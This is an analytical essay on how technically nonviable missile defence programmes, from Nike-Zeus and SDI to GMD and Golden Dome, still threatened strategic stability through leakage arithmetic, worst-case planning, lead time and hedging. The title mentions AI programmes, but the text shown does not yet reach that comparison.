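# How unworkable missile defence programmes unsettled nuclear relations, and what this suggests about AI programmes

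## What is missile defence, and what does strategic stability mean?

Missile defence is the effort to destroy long-range ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight. The United States has worked on it for more than 65 years but has never built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. Moscow has still spent heavily on weapons to get past American defences, even though many Russian defence analysts think no country can shield its whole territory.

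The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that no system so far had proved effective against a realistic attack, despite American spending of about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. *Nuclear Dynamics in a Multipolar Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense World* (Ferguson and MacDonald, 2017) reports similar doubts among Russian analysts. The study, which drew on conversations with more than 70 experts in China, India and the United States, also found that Russia and China worried less about the defences the United States had than about what those defences could become over the following years and decades. The dispute continues over the newest American plan, which *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) opposes.

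### How a missile flies, and where a defence can stop it

A ballistic missile fires its engines only at the start of its flight, then coasts like a thrown ball. Missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres are called intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs. One fired from North Korea would travel the 11,000 kilometres to Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society panel divides such a flight into three phases.

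The boost phase is the three to five minutes when a missile's engines burn. The missile is easy to see because its exhaust glows brightly. It has not yet released its warheads, so one hit can dispose of everything it carries. But the defender has almost no time, so an interceptor rocket on land, on a ship or on an aircraft must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the interception point, fly at 5 kilometres per second or faster, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Interceptors in orbit can pass over places that ships and aircraft cannot safely approach, but they then move out of range, so a defender would need many hundreds or even thousands to keep one within reach of a single launch site at all times.

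In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the warhead travels through space. The defender has more time in this phase than in any other, but the warhead is also hardest to identify. It flies among spent rocket stages, scraps of insulation and perhaps decoys, which all follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The defence has to pick out the warhead and then hit it while it is moving at more than 7 kilometres per second.

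Re-entry, or the terminal phase, begins at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and lasts a minute at most. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must therefore be close to what they protect, and each site can cover only a limited area, such as one city or one military base.

An interceptor must reach the warhead in time and then destroy it. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, describes how the American interceptors of the 1960s and 1970s carried nuclear warheads that were lethal within about a mile, so a near miss was enough. The US Army later developed "hit-to-kill" interceptors, which ram the incoming warhead. After three misses, the method worked in a flight test in June 1984.

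### Deterrence and the second strike

Without a reliable way to stop missiles, nuclear states have relied on deterrence by retaliation, in which each holds back from attacking because it expects unbearable damage in return. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy most of the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Deterrence holds as long as both governments believe that enough weapons would survive a first strike to inflict that damage. This is why nuclear states hide missiles in submarines and bury them in hardened silos.

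A country can make itself less safe by taking away its rival's second strike. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them at the first warning, even a false one. The country's safety can therefore depend on the rival's confidence in its own ability to retaliate.

President Dwight Eisenhower acted on a similar idea in 1955, when he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. On this reasoning, Americans would be safer if Soviet leaders could see for themselves that nobody was preparing to attack them. The Soviet government refused, saying that the photographs would help an attacker find targets.

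In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told an audience in San Francisco that the US and Soviet arsenals had grown so large that neither country could take away the other's ability to retaliate, even with a missile defence. He thought it sensible to negotiate limits on both offensive and defensive weapons.

Governments are determined to keep this power. *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), the executive order behind the newest American programme, published in the Federal Register, commits the United States to defend its citizens against "any foreign aerial attack" and, in the next line, to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability". Russian and Chinese planners want the same guarantee, and a defence that could stop any attack would remove it.

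### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability combines two conditions. The first, crisis stability, exists when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It was lacking in the early 1950s, when the US Air Force kept its bombers at a small number of crowded airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed most of them. This gave an attacker a reason to strike while the bombers were on the ground, and the Americans a reason to launch them early. A missile submarine at sea removes much of this pressure because its crew can wait to launch.

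Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels pressure to enlarge or change its forces because of what the other builds. Suppose one country has 100 warheads and thinks that is just enough to deter its neighbour. The neighbour builds 50 interceptors. The first country cannot know how many would work, so it plans for the worst and adds 50 warheads. The neighbour responds to the 150 warheads by ordering more interceptors. Both countries end up poorer and more heavily armed, even though neither wanted a war.

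James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, traces both conditions to a government's fear that its opponent might gain by using nuclear weapons first. A government with this fear may consider firing its own weapons if it has only minutes or days to respond, and it builds more weapons if it has years.

Stability in this sense does not require equal forces. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1958 that the balance should be judged by its stability. He concluded, perversely in many people's view, that weapons that can only hit cities are safer than weapons that can destroy the other side's forces, because they give neither side a reason to strike quickly. By this reasoning, missile defence can help or harm stability, depending on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos protect a country's own second strike, but interceptors around cities weaken its rival's second strike, and may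 do so even if they could not cope with a full attack.

Governments disagree about what "strategic stability" means. American officials mostly use it in the narrow sense set out here. Russian officials also use it to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or a generally peaceful international order. Chinese officials have sometimes denied that it applies to China, because they think it presupposes a rough nuclear balance. Some critics doubt that stability is entirely good, because two governments that feel sure no conflict will turn nuclear may be more willing to start a small one.

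### The programmes

Seven programmes make up most of the record. The dates for the American ones up to 1983 follow Spinardi.

- **Nike-Zeus (late 1950s to 1963):** a US Army interceptor with a nuclear warhead, which McNamara declined to deploy and replaced with a more advanced project, Nike-X.
- **The Moscow system (deployment under way by 1967, and still in place):** Soviet, later Russian, nuclear-armed interceptors around the capital.
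- **Sentinel (1967 to 1969):** an American plan for a "thin" defence, mainly of cities, against the few missiles that China might build.
- **Safeguard (1969 to 1976):** Sentinel's successor, with the task of protecting American missile silos; the Army completed one site, in North Dakota.
- **SDI (announced March 1983):** the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's research programme for a shield against a massive Soviet attack, which never led to a deployed system.
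- **GMD (deployed from 2004):** Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with interceptors in Alaska and California against a small attack, above all from North Korea.
- **Golden Dome (ordered January 2025):** an American plan for a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary.

### What "nonviable" means

These programmes had different aims, so what counts as failure differs between them. Sentinel and Safeguard, for example, used the same interceptors and radars to defend different things. Ten of the fifteen areas that Sentinel was to defend were major cities. After protests from people who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, the Nixon administration moved the sites away from cities and assigned the system to guard missile silos.

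Defending missile silos is, in theory, much easier than defending cities. A defence that lets through one warhead in ten would fail a city but may be good enough for silos, since retaliation requires only that enough missiles survive. Spinardi argues that a perfect defence was demanded only in particular periods. Safeguard fell short of even the lower standard. Bell Labs, the main contractor, believed that the system could not adequately perform its missions, and President Nixon had heard this by April 1970.

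The effectiveness of a missile defence also depends on the size of the attack. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, priced a national defence broadly in line with the Golden Dome order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office had to invent a design because the Pentagon had not published one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that this design includes 7,800 satellites with interceptors, enough to engage up to ten ICBMs launched almost together. The office expected that the whole system could engage an attack by North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China, but that a full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

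A missile defence is nonviable when it cannot do what its programme promised against the rival that the programme alarmed. Viability therefore depends on the defence's aim and the attacker. The budget office's design would be nonviable as a defence against all of Russia's missiles, but could still be worth having against North Korea's.

GMD fits the definition badly because it worried Russia and China, but its sponsors promised only to stop an accidental or unauthorised launch of one or a few missiles from either country. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) describes a policy that stayed fairly constant after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. The United States sought a limited defence against states such as North Korea, and the Obama administration ruled out any useful defence against coercive missile strikes by Russia or China. In 2016, though, Congress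 removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat, which allowed for larger ambitions. Calling GMD nonviable against a deliberate Russian attack therefore holds it to a standard that its sponsors did not set. The American Physical Society panel rated current American capabilities against North Korea, now the programme's main concern, as low and likely to stay low for 15 years.

Nobody has used a missile defence against a nuclear attack, so all such verdicts are judgements based on physics, engineers' assessments and tests. Each test cost around $100 million when Spinardi wrote. Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of testing, conceded in 2000 that realistic trials across the full range of possible attacks were impractical. Supporters and critics nonetheless agree on a good deal. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) credits SDI with tremendous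 technological advances, but also reports that the United States has no boost-phase defence and only an extremely limited midcourse defence against China's advanced missiles.

Whether Golden Dome will work can only be forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says all the technology it needs already exists. The programme's aim is also less settled than the order suggests. The order covers attacks from major powers, whereas earlier policy relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. But the first stage, due by 2028, has a smaller task. Guetlein said in September 2026 that it is meant to deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage, using technology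 that is not yet ready, would follow in 2035.

Budget cuts may narrow the aim further. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators cut the administration's request for the programme. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, a critic's account, puts the cut at $8.1 billion out of $17.5 billion. Golden Dome could meet its first-stage aim and still fall far short of what the order that created it called for.

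## Why could none of these systems stop a large nuclear attack?

No interceptor hits its target every time, so a defence fires several at each incoming warhead. The number of warheads that still get through depends on how often a single interceptor hits and how many the defender can fire at each one. An attacker can add warheads, which leaves fewer interceptors for each, and can also make each warhead harder to hit.

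### The arithmetic of leakage

If each interceptor destroys its warhead with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the defence fires n interceptors at every warhead and the misses are independent, like coin tosses, all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, which is the share of warheads expected to get through.

With p = 0.5 and n = 4, the share of warheads that gets through is 0.0625. Out of 1,000 warheads, about 62 arrive, and the defender has used 4,000 interceptors. Stopping almost 94 percent of an attack would be an excellent result against ordinary bombs, but the American Physical Society panel estimates that a single nuclear warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people.

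The defender can fire more interceptors or build better ones. Against 1,000 warheads, firing ten interceptors at each would take 10,000 interceptors and let through about one warhead. Firing four at each would do almost as well if each interceptor hit 80 percent of the time.

All of these figures hold only if misses are independent, but in practice misses often have a common cause. If a decoy fools the first interceptor, it will probably fool the next three too, because they carry the same kind of sensor and look for the same features. A design flaw shared by every interceptor has the same effect.

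Suppose instead that one warhead in five travels with a decoy so good that every interceptor misses the warhead, while interceptors hit the remaining warheads with probability 0.625. The average hit rate is still one half, so a series of tests could produce the same score as before. But four interceptors per warhead now let through about 216 warheads in 1,000 instead of 62. If the defender doubles the number to eight per warhead, only about four would get through if misses were independent. With the decoys, about 200 still get through, so the extra 4,000 interceptors stop only about 16 more warheads.

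### Decoys and saturation

A countermeasure is anything that helps a warhead get past a defence. Decoys are among the simplest, and they work best in the midcourse phase, when light and heavy objects follow the same path. An attacker can release balloons of metal-coated plastic that look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. It can also disguise the warhead by putting it inside a balloon, or give every object a different shape, temperature and wobble so that the warhead no longer stands out.

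The kill vehicle, the part of a GMD interceptor that rams the target, has little time to tell these objects apart. Its infrared sensor first detects them as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. Ground radars can help, but current kill vehicles have limited ability to receive and use new information after separating from their rockets.

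Knowledge of decoys extends beyond the great powers. In 1999 American intelligence agencies judged that Russia and China had worked on countermeasures for decades and would probably sell the technology. The agencies expected new missile states to have simple countermeasures of their own by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that resembles it on radar. It has not demonstrated countermeasures in a long-range missile test, so outsiders do not know how well its decoys would work.

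Good decoys also use up the defender's interceptors, which is known as saturation. GMD has 44 interceptors, and the American Physical Society panel expects operators to fire four or five at each object they cannot rule out as a warhead. At that rate, they are enough for at most 11 objects, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys could exhaust the supply. The Pentagon plans to add 21 interceptors that each carry several kill vehicles. These could attack more objects, but would not by themselves make the warhead easier to identify.

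A defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only if the warhead survived, a tactic called "shoot-look-shoot". This requires sensors that can confirm that the interceptor destroyed a real warhead and not a decoy or a piece of rocket. GMD does not appear to have such sensors, and the Pentagon has never tested the system using this tactic.

### Blinding the defence

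An attacker can also target the sensors. GMD relies on a small number of large radars, spread from Japan to Greenland, and on satellites that detect launches. Each has few substitutes. The radars closest to North Korea are within range of its shorter-range missiles, so North Korea could begin an attack on the United States by striking them.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind several sensors at once. It creates a cloud of electrically charged gas, which weakens and bends radar signals. According to the American Physical Society panel, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would produce a charged region more than 400 kilometres wide. Within 15 minutes it would extend from an altitude of below 300 kilometres to almost 1,000 kilometres. Pentagon research in 1963 found that much smaller and thinner clouds caused average errors of 4 kilometres in the type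 of radar that GMD uses for tracking. An interceptor cannot work with errors that large, because it has to hit an object about a metre long.

Higher-frequency radars might see through parts of the cloud, though they would be worse at telling warheads from decoys. The explosion would also light up the sky in infrared, which could prevent kill vehicles from finding their targets. An attacker could plan such an explosion in advance. It could also fit its warheads with fuses that set them off when an interceptor comes close, in which case each interception could make the next one harder.

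### Beam weapons

Destroying missiles in the boost phase would avoid much of this trouble, because most decoys are still packed inside the missile. SDI's supporters hoped to do this with directed-energy weapons, which would fire laser light or fast-moving particles across thousands of kilometres in a fraction of a second.

The American Physical Society's 1987 *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* found that every candidate beam weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy in each pulse, and one type of chemical laser needed 100,000 times more power. The systems for aiming the beams and tracking the targets needed similar improvements.

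The study concluded that nobody had enough information to decide whether such weapons were possible, and that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research to get it. It also cast doubt on whether expensive satellites could survive an attack, and suggested that the Soviet Union might be able to defeat the weapons more easily and cheaply than the United States could build them. It did not assess costs, and it looked at rocket interceptors only where they might support the beams.

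Supporters of SDI disputed these findings. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987), Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argued over ten technical points with Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel, who had chaired the study. Canavan showed that the study's summary had understated the power of existing chemical lasers. The chairmen accepted the correction, which reduced the required improvement for these lasers from 100-fold to 20-fold. They blamed the error on changes in the government's secrecy rules during the review.

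Canavan thought the true gap was smaller still. He argued that many modest lasers in low orbits would be enough against the Soviet missiles of the time, and that existing lasers had about a third of the power needed. The chairmen replied that satellites in low orbits would be the hardest to protect, and that engineers could not simply enlarge the best existing laser but would need a different design. Canavan had found a real mistake, but it concerned only one type of laser, and the other large gaps remained.

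The most unusual candidate was the X-ray laser, which would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to produce an intense burst of X-rays. By 1987 scientists had shown that such a device could work, but not that it could be made into a useful weapon. X-rays do not travel far through air, so the laser could attack only targets above an altitude of about 80 kilometres. Because the device would be light for its power, the military might have kept it on the ground and launched it when an attack began. The United States never deployed one. In 2025 the American Physical Society panel reported wide agreement that no aircraft, drone or satellite laser able to destroy ICBMs in the boost phase would be feasible within 15 years.

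### Interceptors in orbit

SDI also produced a simpler idea, called Brilliant Pebbles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes it as a kill vehicle housed in a small satellite with its own sensors, so that it did not need separate satellites to find targets. The number of launches it required was extremely demanding for the time, and the United States never deployed it. The Golden Dome order has revived the idea by calling for interceptors in orbit that can strike missiles in the boost phase.

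Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over oceans or other countries when an attack begins. Engineers measure this with the "absentee ratio", which compares the number within reach of a launch with the total in orbit.

The American Physical Society panel analysed the case of the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean ICBM that burns for 289 seconds. It assumed that sensors would confirm the launch after 45 seconds and that computers would need another 20 seconds to work out where to aim. Interceptors would therefore leave their satellites 65 seconds after the launch and have to hit the missile within the next 220 seconds. In that time they could reach a target about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers only about 0.6 percent of the Earth's surface. The panel found that the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to keep at least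 one within reach at all times.

The Hwasong-18, a newer solid-fuel missile, burns for only about 170 seconds. Even with faster detection, an interceptor would have about 120 seconds to reach it, so each interceptor could cover a much smaller area. The panel's estimates for both missiles are as follows.

| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
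|---|---:|---:|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the size of the attack, because each missile needs an interceptor within reach at the same moment. Other satellites would arrive overhead after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched at longer intervals would be easier to deal with. An attacker would therefore want to launch them together.

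Most of the panel's assumptions favour the defence. The panel assumed that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the East Coast, the West Coast and the Midwest. However, choosing orbits that keep the satellites at the most useful latitudes might cut the totals by as much as half, although the panel doubted that the full reduction was achievable.

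A model devised by supporters of missile defence gives similar numbers. Canavan and the physicist Edward Teller developed it in 1990 to calculate how many interceptors could counter Soviet missile fields. Lair and colleagues applied it to present-day North Korean, Chinese and Russian missiles and found that the United States would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. They also point out that the government would have to keep replacing satellites in low orbit, because they eventually fall back to Earth.

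An attacker has other ways to defeat these satellites. It could shoot down some of them to open a gap before launching its missiles, or attack the system while it is still being built. It could also launch decoy rockets alongside its missiles, or program the missiles to swerve.

### GMD's test record

GMD is the only system now deployed to protect the United States from ICBMs. Between 1999 and the American Physical Society report of February 2025, its interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 out of 20 tests. By the leakage formula, four interceptors with a 55 percent hit rate would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping a single warhead. But that figure holds only if each interceptor's chance of missing is independent of the others and the tests resemble an attack.

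The tests resembled a real attack only loosely. Only two of the 20 used a target with the range of an ICBM. In every successful interception, the testers chose a time of day when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. The Pentagon has never tested the system against several attacking missiles at once. Operators would rely on firing several interceptors at each target, but the Pentagon has tested this only once, with two.

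How the programme began is part of the explanation. President George W. Bush set a deadline of 2004 for deploying the system, and the Pentagon exempted it from the usual rule that a weapon must pass its tests before the government buys it. The Pentagon put most of the interceptors in silos before their design had intercepted a single target. Tests now cost $200 million to $300 million each, and a failure is embarrassing, so officials have little reason to test more often or make the tests harder. The US Navy, by contrast, tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still fires about five a year.

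Some evidence does favour the system. In 2024 the Pentagon's testing office concluded that GMD had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors and command systems were available. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, rejected the first edition of the physicists' report, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

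Successes against shorter-range missiles are weaker evidence than they seem. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies probably intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest. These missiles flew at less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead, and Iran had given advance warning. The ones that got through did little damage to the air bases they hit, but if the same share of nuclear missiles had got through, the result would have been a catastrophe.

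### Nitze's criteria and the cost of an extra missile

Reagan's government accepted that a defence could work and still be a bad idea. Paul Nitze, the administration's senior adviser on arms control, set out conditions for deploying SDI in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* explains that the speech was part of a plan to reduce nuclear weapons over ten years and then rely increasingly on defences.

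Time reported that a defence had to meet two conditions. First, it had to be able to survive an attack, since otherwise its parts would be "tempting targets". Second, adding to the defence had to be cheaper for the defender than adding enough weapons to overcome it was for the attacker, which became known as being "cost-effective at the margin". Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, also lists a more basic condition, that the defence be feasible at all.

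Each condition corresponds to one of the two kinds of stability. The US State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) explained that a vulnerable defence would give an enemy a reason to strike it first in a crisis. A defence that was expensive to extend would encourage the enemy to build enough missiles to overwhelm it, but if the defence was cheap to extend, building more missiles would waste the enemy's money.

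The defence meets the second condition if the ratio of what the defender must spend to stop one more missile to what the attacker must spend to add it is below 1. GMD's existing interceptors cost about $70 million each, so using four against one missile costs about $280 million. The American Physical Society panel estimates that an additional ICBM costs about $20 million, based on the cost of the American Minuteman III. The ratio is therefore about 14 to 1 against the defence, not counting any decoys the attacker might add.

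Interceptors in orbit do far worse. The panel estimated that a system able to stop ten Hwasong-15s, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would cost between $100 billion and $180 billion to build and launch. It concluded that the defender would have to spend 1,000 times as much as the attacker for each additional missile. Its own figures give a lower ratio, between 500 and 900 to 1, which still fails the test by a wide margin.

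Defenders of the idea reply that these prices are out of date. The panel took its costs from a 2012 study, and launching a kilogram into orbit on the Falcon Heavy, a large commercial rocket, now costs between a ninth and a sixteenth of what that study assumed. Electronics and sensors have also become lighter. SpaceX's Starlink network of more than 10,000 satellites shows that a company can build and launch them in very large numbers.

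Cheaper satellites would greatly reduce the cost of the defence, but probably not by enough. The panel cites a cost of about $3 million per tonne for building and launching Starlink satellites. At that price, the system for ten Hwasong-15s would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion for each missile. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's would fall to about 50 to 1. An interceptor also has to do much more than a communications satellite, and the panel knew of no case in which the Pentagon had achieved such commercial savings across a whole system.

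The attacker's costs are also open to dispute. In 1985 a Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* answered that countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than SDI's critics believed. This argument had some merit. For example, the Soviet Union could have protected a missile from lasers with a heat-resistant layer, but the added weight would have left less room for warheads. Canavan calculated that a shielded missile could carry only 30 to 50 percent of its usual warheads, while Bloembergen and Patel put the figure at 60 to 70 percent. Even on their figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about a third of the warheads on each missile or build more missiles to carry them.

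### Small and accidental attacks

Some advocates of missile defence now argue for a system that could stop a small attack. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists the attacks they have in mind. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs, each with several warheads. A Russian submarine acting without orders could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Russia or China might launch a dozen missiles, with 60 warheads, to force the United States to back down in a crisis. A single missile fired by accident could carry five to ten warheads.

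Even one missile with ten warheads would be difficult for GMD to stop. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use 40 of the 44 available. If each interceptor had an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, the chance of stopping all ten warheads would be only about 52 percent, though stopping eight or nine would still save many lives. An accidental launch would be easier to handle in some respects than a deliberate attack, because nobody would have attacked the radars first or timed other missiles to arrive together, but the missile might still release its decoys.

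The American Physical Society panel accepts that GMD, with its planned additions, may offer some protection against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The Pentagon's testing office reached a similar verdict. The disagreement is mainly about whether a real North Korean attack would be that simple. The planned system might stop a few missiles if the decoys are poor, but if they are good, adding more interceptors of the same kind would help little.

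There is no such dispute about a full attack by Russia or China. Lamb and Grego, who led the panel's work, see no prospect of stopping one in the foreseeable future, and the Congressional Budget Office expected one to overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion design. A defence would have to find and destroy hundreds or thousands of warheads among many more decoys, while the attacker tried to blind its radars and shoot down its satellites. Protecting every American city from a major nuclear power is not feasible, though whether a defence could protect missile silos, a less demanding aim, is still debatable.

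## How can a defence that does not work still endanger a rival?

A missile defence that would collapse under a full attack can still alarm a rival for five reasons. The defence may stop the few warheads the rival has left after a first strike, which is the only one of the five that requires it to work at all. The rival may overrate the defence out of caution. The defence may improve faster than the rival can respond, and some of its technology may be useful for attack. Finally, the decision to build it may look like a sign of hostile plans.

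These are forms of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes other states less safe. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of fixed forts, by contrast, protects a country without posing much threat to its neighbours.

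Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of "offensive" and "defensive". A government that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so Jervis counted city defences as mainly offensive. He thought that trying to regain such protection would create a severe security dilemma even if the government had no aggressive plans.

### Ragged retaliation

A country that has suffered a first strike cannot retaliate with its whole arsenal. Its second strike is likely to be small and badly coordinated. Some missile crews may have lost contact with their commanders, and the surviving missiles may launch at different times. A defence that could not stop a full attack may have enough interceptors to stop this smaller one.

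In a hypothetical case, a country has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike leaves it with 50. It retaliates with all 50, and the attacker, which has 100 interceptors, fires two at each warhead. If each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, each warhead has a 25 percent chance of getting through (0.5 × 0.5). On average, the defence stops 37.5 warheads and 12.5 arrive.

Now suppose the same country fires first, with all 1,000 warheads. The other side has enough interceptors for only 50 of them and again stops 37.5. That is under 4 percent of a full attack, but 75 percent of the 50 warheads that would survive a first strike.

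| Warheads that arrive | No defence | 100 interceptors |
|---|---:|---:|
| The country fires all 1,000 first | 1,000 | 962.5 |
| The country waits and fires its 50 survivors | 50 | 12.5 |

The defence takes away very little of the country's striking power if the country fires early, but most of what remains if it waits. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Missile Defense Strategy, Policies, and Programs*, Panda (2021) argued that even modest defences can therefore give a frightened government a strong incentive to use its weapons first.

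The effect grows as arsenals shrink. If the country had only 200 warheads and the same 5 percent survived, the attacker could fire ten interceptors at each of the ten remaining warheads, and probably none would get through. As Panda points out, the United States and Russia acknowledged in the preamble to New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, that the link between offensive and defensive weapons becomes more important as nuclear arsenals get smaller.

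This argument assumes that the attacker can destroy most of its rival's weapons in a first strike. That would be very hard against a country with missile submarines hidden at sea, and easier against one with a few missiles at known sites.

It also assumes that the defence works fairly well against a small attack, which is hard to reconcile with the technical case against missile defence. If a few good decoys would defeat the defence, they could protect the surviving warheads too. Suppose decoys cut each interceptor's chance of hitting to 10 percent. Two interceptors fired at the same warhead would then stop it only 19 percent of the time, and about 40 of the 50 survivors would arrive. Someone who thinks decoys make a defence worthless cannot also claim that it would stop most of a weakened second strike, unless the first strike has somehow left the survivors without decoys.

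### Worst-case planning

The rival's planners do not know how often the interceptors would hit. They may choose to assume the worst, because overrating the defence wastes money, while underrating it could leave their country unable to retaliate.

Suppose the planners want 50 warheads to arrive after a first strike, as many as would have arrived before the defence existed. To be safe, they assume that the 100 interceptors, fired in pairs, will destroy 50 warheads. They now need 100 warheads to survive the first strike. If only 5 percent of the arsenal survives, they need 2,000 warheads, twice as many as before.

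Not all of this increase comes from caution. Planners who knew that each interceptor hit half the time would expect to lose 37.5 warheads, so they would want 87.5 survivors and an arsenal of 1,750. But if decoys cut the hit rate to 10 percent and planners knew this, they would need only 1,190 warheads. The cautious plan would add another 810 to counter interceptions the defence could not make. The worse the defence is, the more of the build-up comes from the planners' uncertainty.

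This reasoning holds only if the rival cannot find out how well the defence works and worries much more about underestimating it than overestimating it. Both conditions are plausible. Even the Pentagon has not tested its defences against realistic attacks, so foreign planners have little evidence of how well they work. Panda says that Russian and Chinese planners, like American ones, tend to plan for the worst, and that promises about the limited aims of American defences have never reassured them.

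The figure of 2,000 warheads also depends on how the country responds. It assumes that 5 percent of the arsenal survives however large the arsenal becomes, which would require the attacker to have enough weapons to destroy most of the new warheads too. The country could instead make its existing weapons harder to destroy. If moving missiles to submarines or mobile launchers raised the survival rate from 5 to 10 percent, 100 of its 1,000 warheads would survive and it would not need to build more.

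*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) also found that the types of weapons in the American and Soviet arsenals, and how each side based them, mattered more to stability than the total number. Cutting weapons without protecting the rest could even make a first strike more tempting. A defence therefore need not set off a race in warhead numbers, though the rival still has to pay for submarines or mobile launchers.

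### Lead time

A rival could avoid much of this expense by waiting to see whether the defence works. Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the rival would need to build its response.

A rival can wait for proof that a defence works if it can prepare its answer in the time between that proof and the defence's deployment. If it needs longer, it must start before the proof by however many extra years it needs. For example, if the defence takes four years to deploy once proven and the answer takes ten years to build, the rival has to start six years before the proof. At that point the defence is still a research project, and it may well fail.

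Strategists use the word "breakout" for a rapid move from limited or permitted activity to a large deployed system. American missile defence has given other countries some reason to fear one. The United States announced plans to deploy GMD in 2002 and declared a limited capability by the end of 2004. In November 2020 a US Navy destroyer shot down an ICBM-class target with the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that the Navy otherwise uses for regional defence. A rival therefore has to consider whether the United States could quickly use interceptors bought for regional defence to defend its homeland too.

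The rival may also respond quickly. Lamb and Grego describe adding warheads to existing missiles as the simplest way to counter a defence, and say Russia could do this rapidly now that New START's limits no longer bind it. A country without spare room on its missiles would have to build more missiles or submarines, which can take many years. The same research programme may therefore put much more pressure on one rival than on another.

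Jervis explains the difference by how much delay and error a state can tolerate. A state that can survive a surprise does not have to respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union led for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

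The lead-time argument fails if the rival would notice a deployment early enough to respond. Jervis observes that large weapons programmes almost always take a fair amount of time and are hard to hide. A defence that needs thousands of satellites would be especially hard to hide, because other countries can count the launches. The lead-time argument is stronger for improvements that outsiders cannot see, such as better software for telling warheads from decoys.

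### When a hedge is worth its cost

A hedge is a costly step taken now against the chance that a rival's programme will succeed later. In the simplest case, a government should hedge when

q × L > C

where q is the chance that the defence succeeds, L is the loss the government would suffer if it had not prepared, and C is the cost of the hedge. Jervis describes a similar calculation when he says that a state deciding whether to cooperate must weigh each outcome by its probability.

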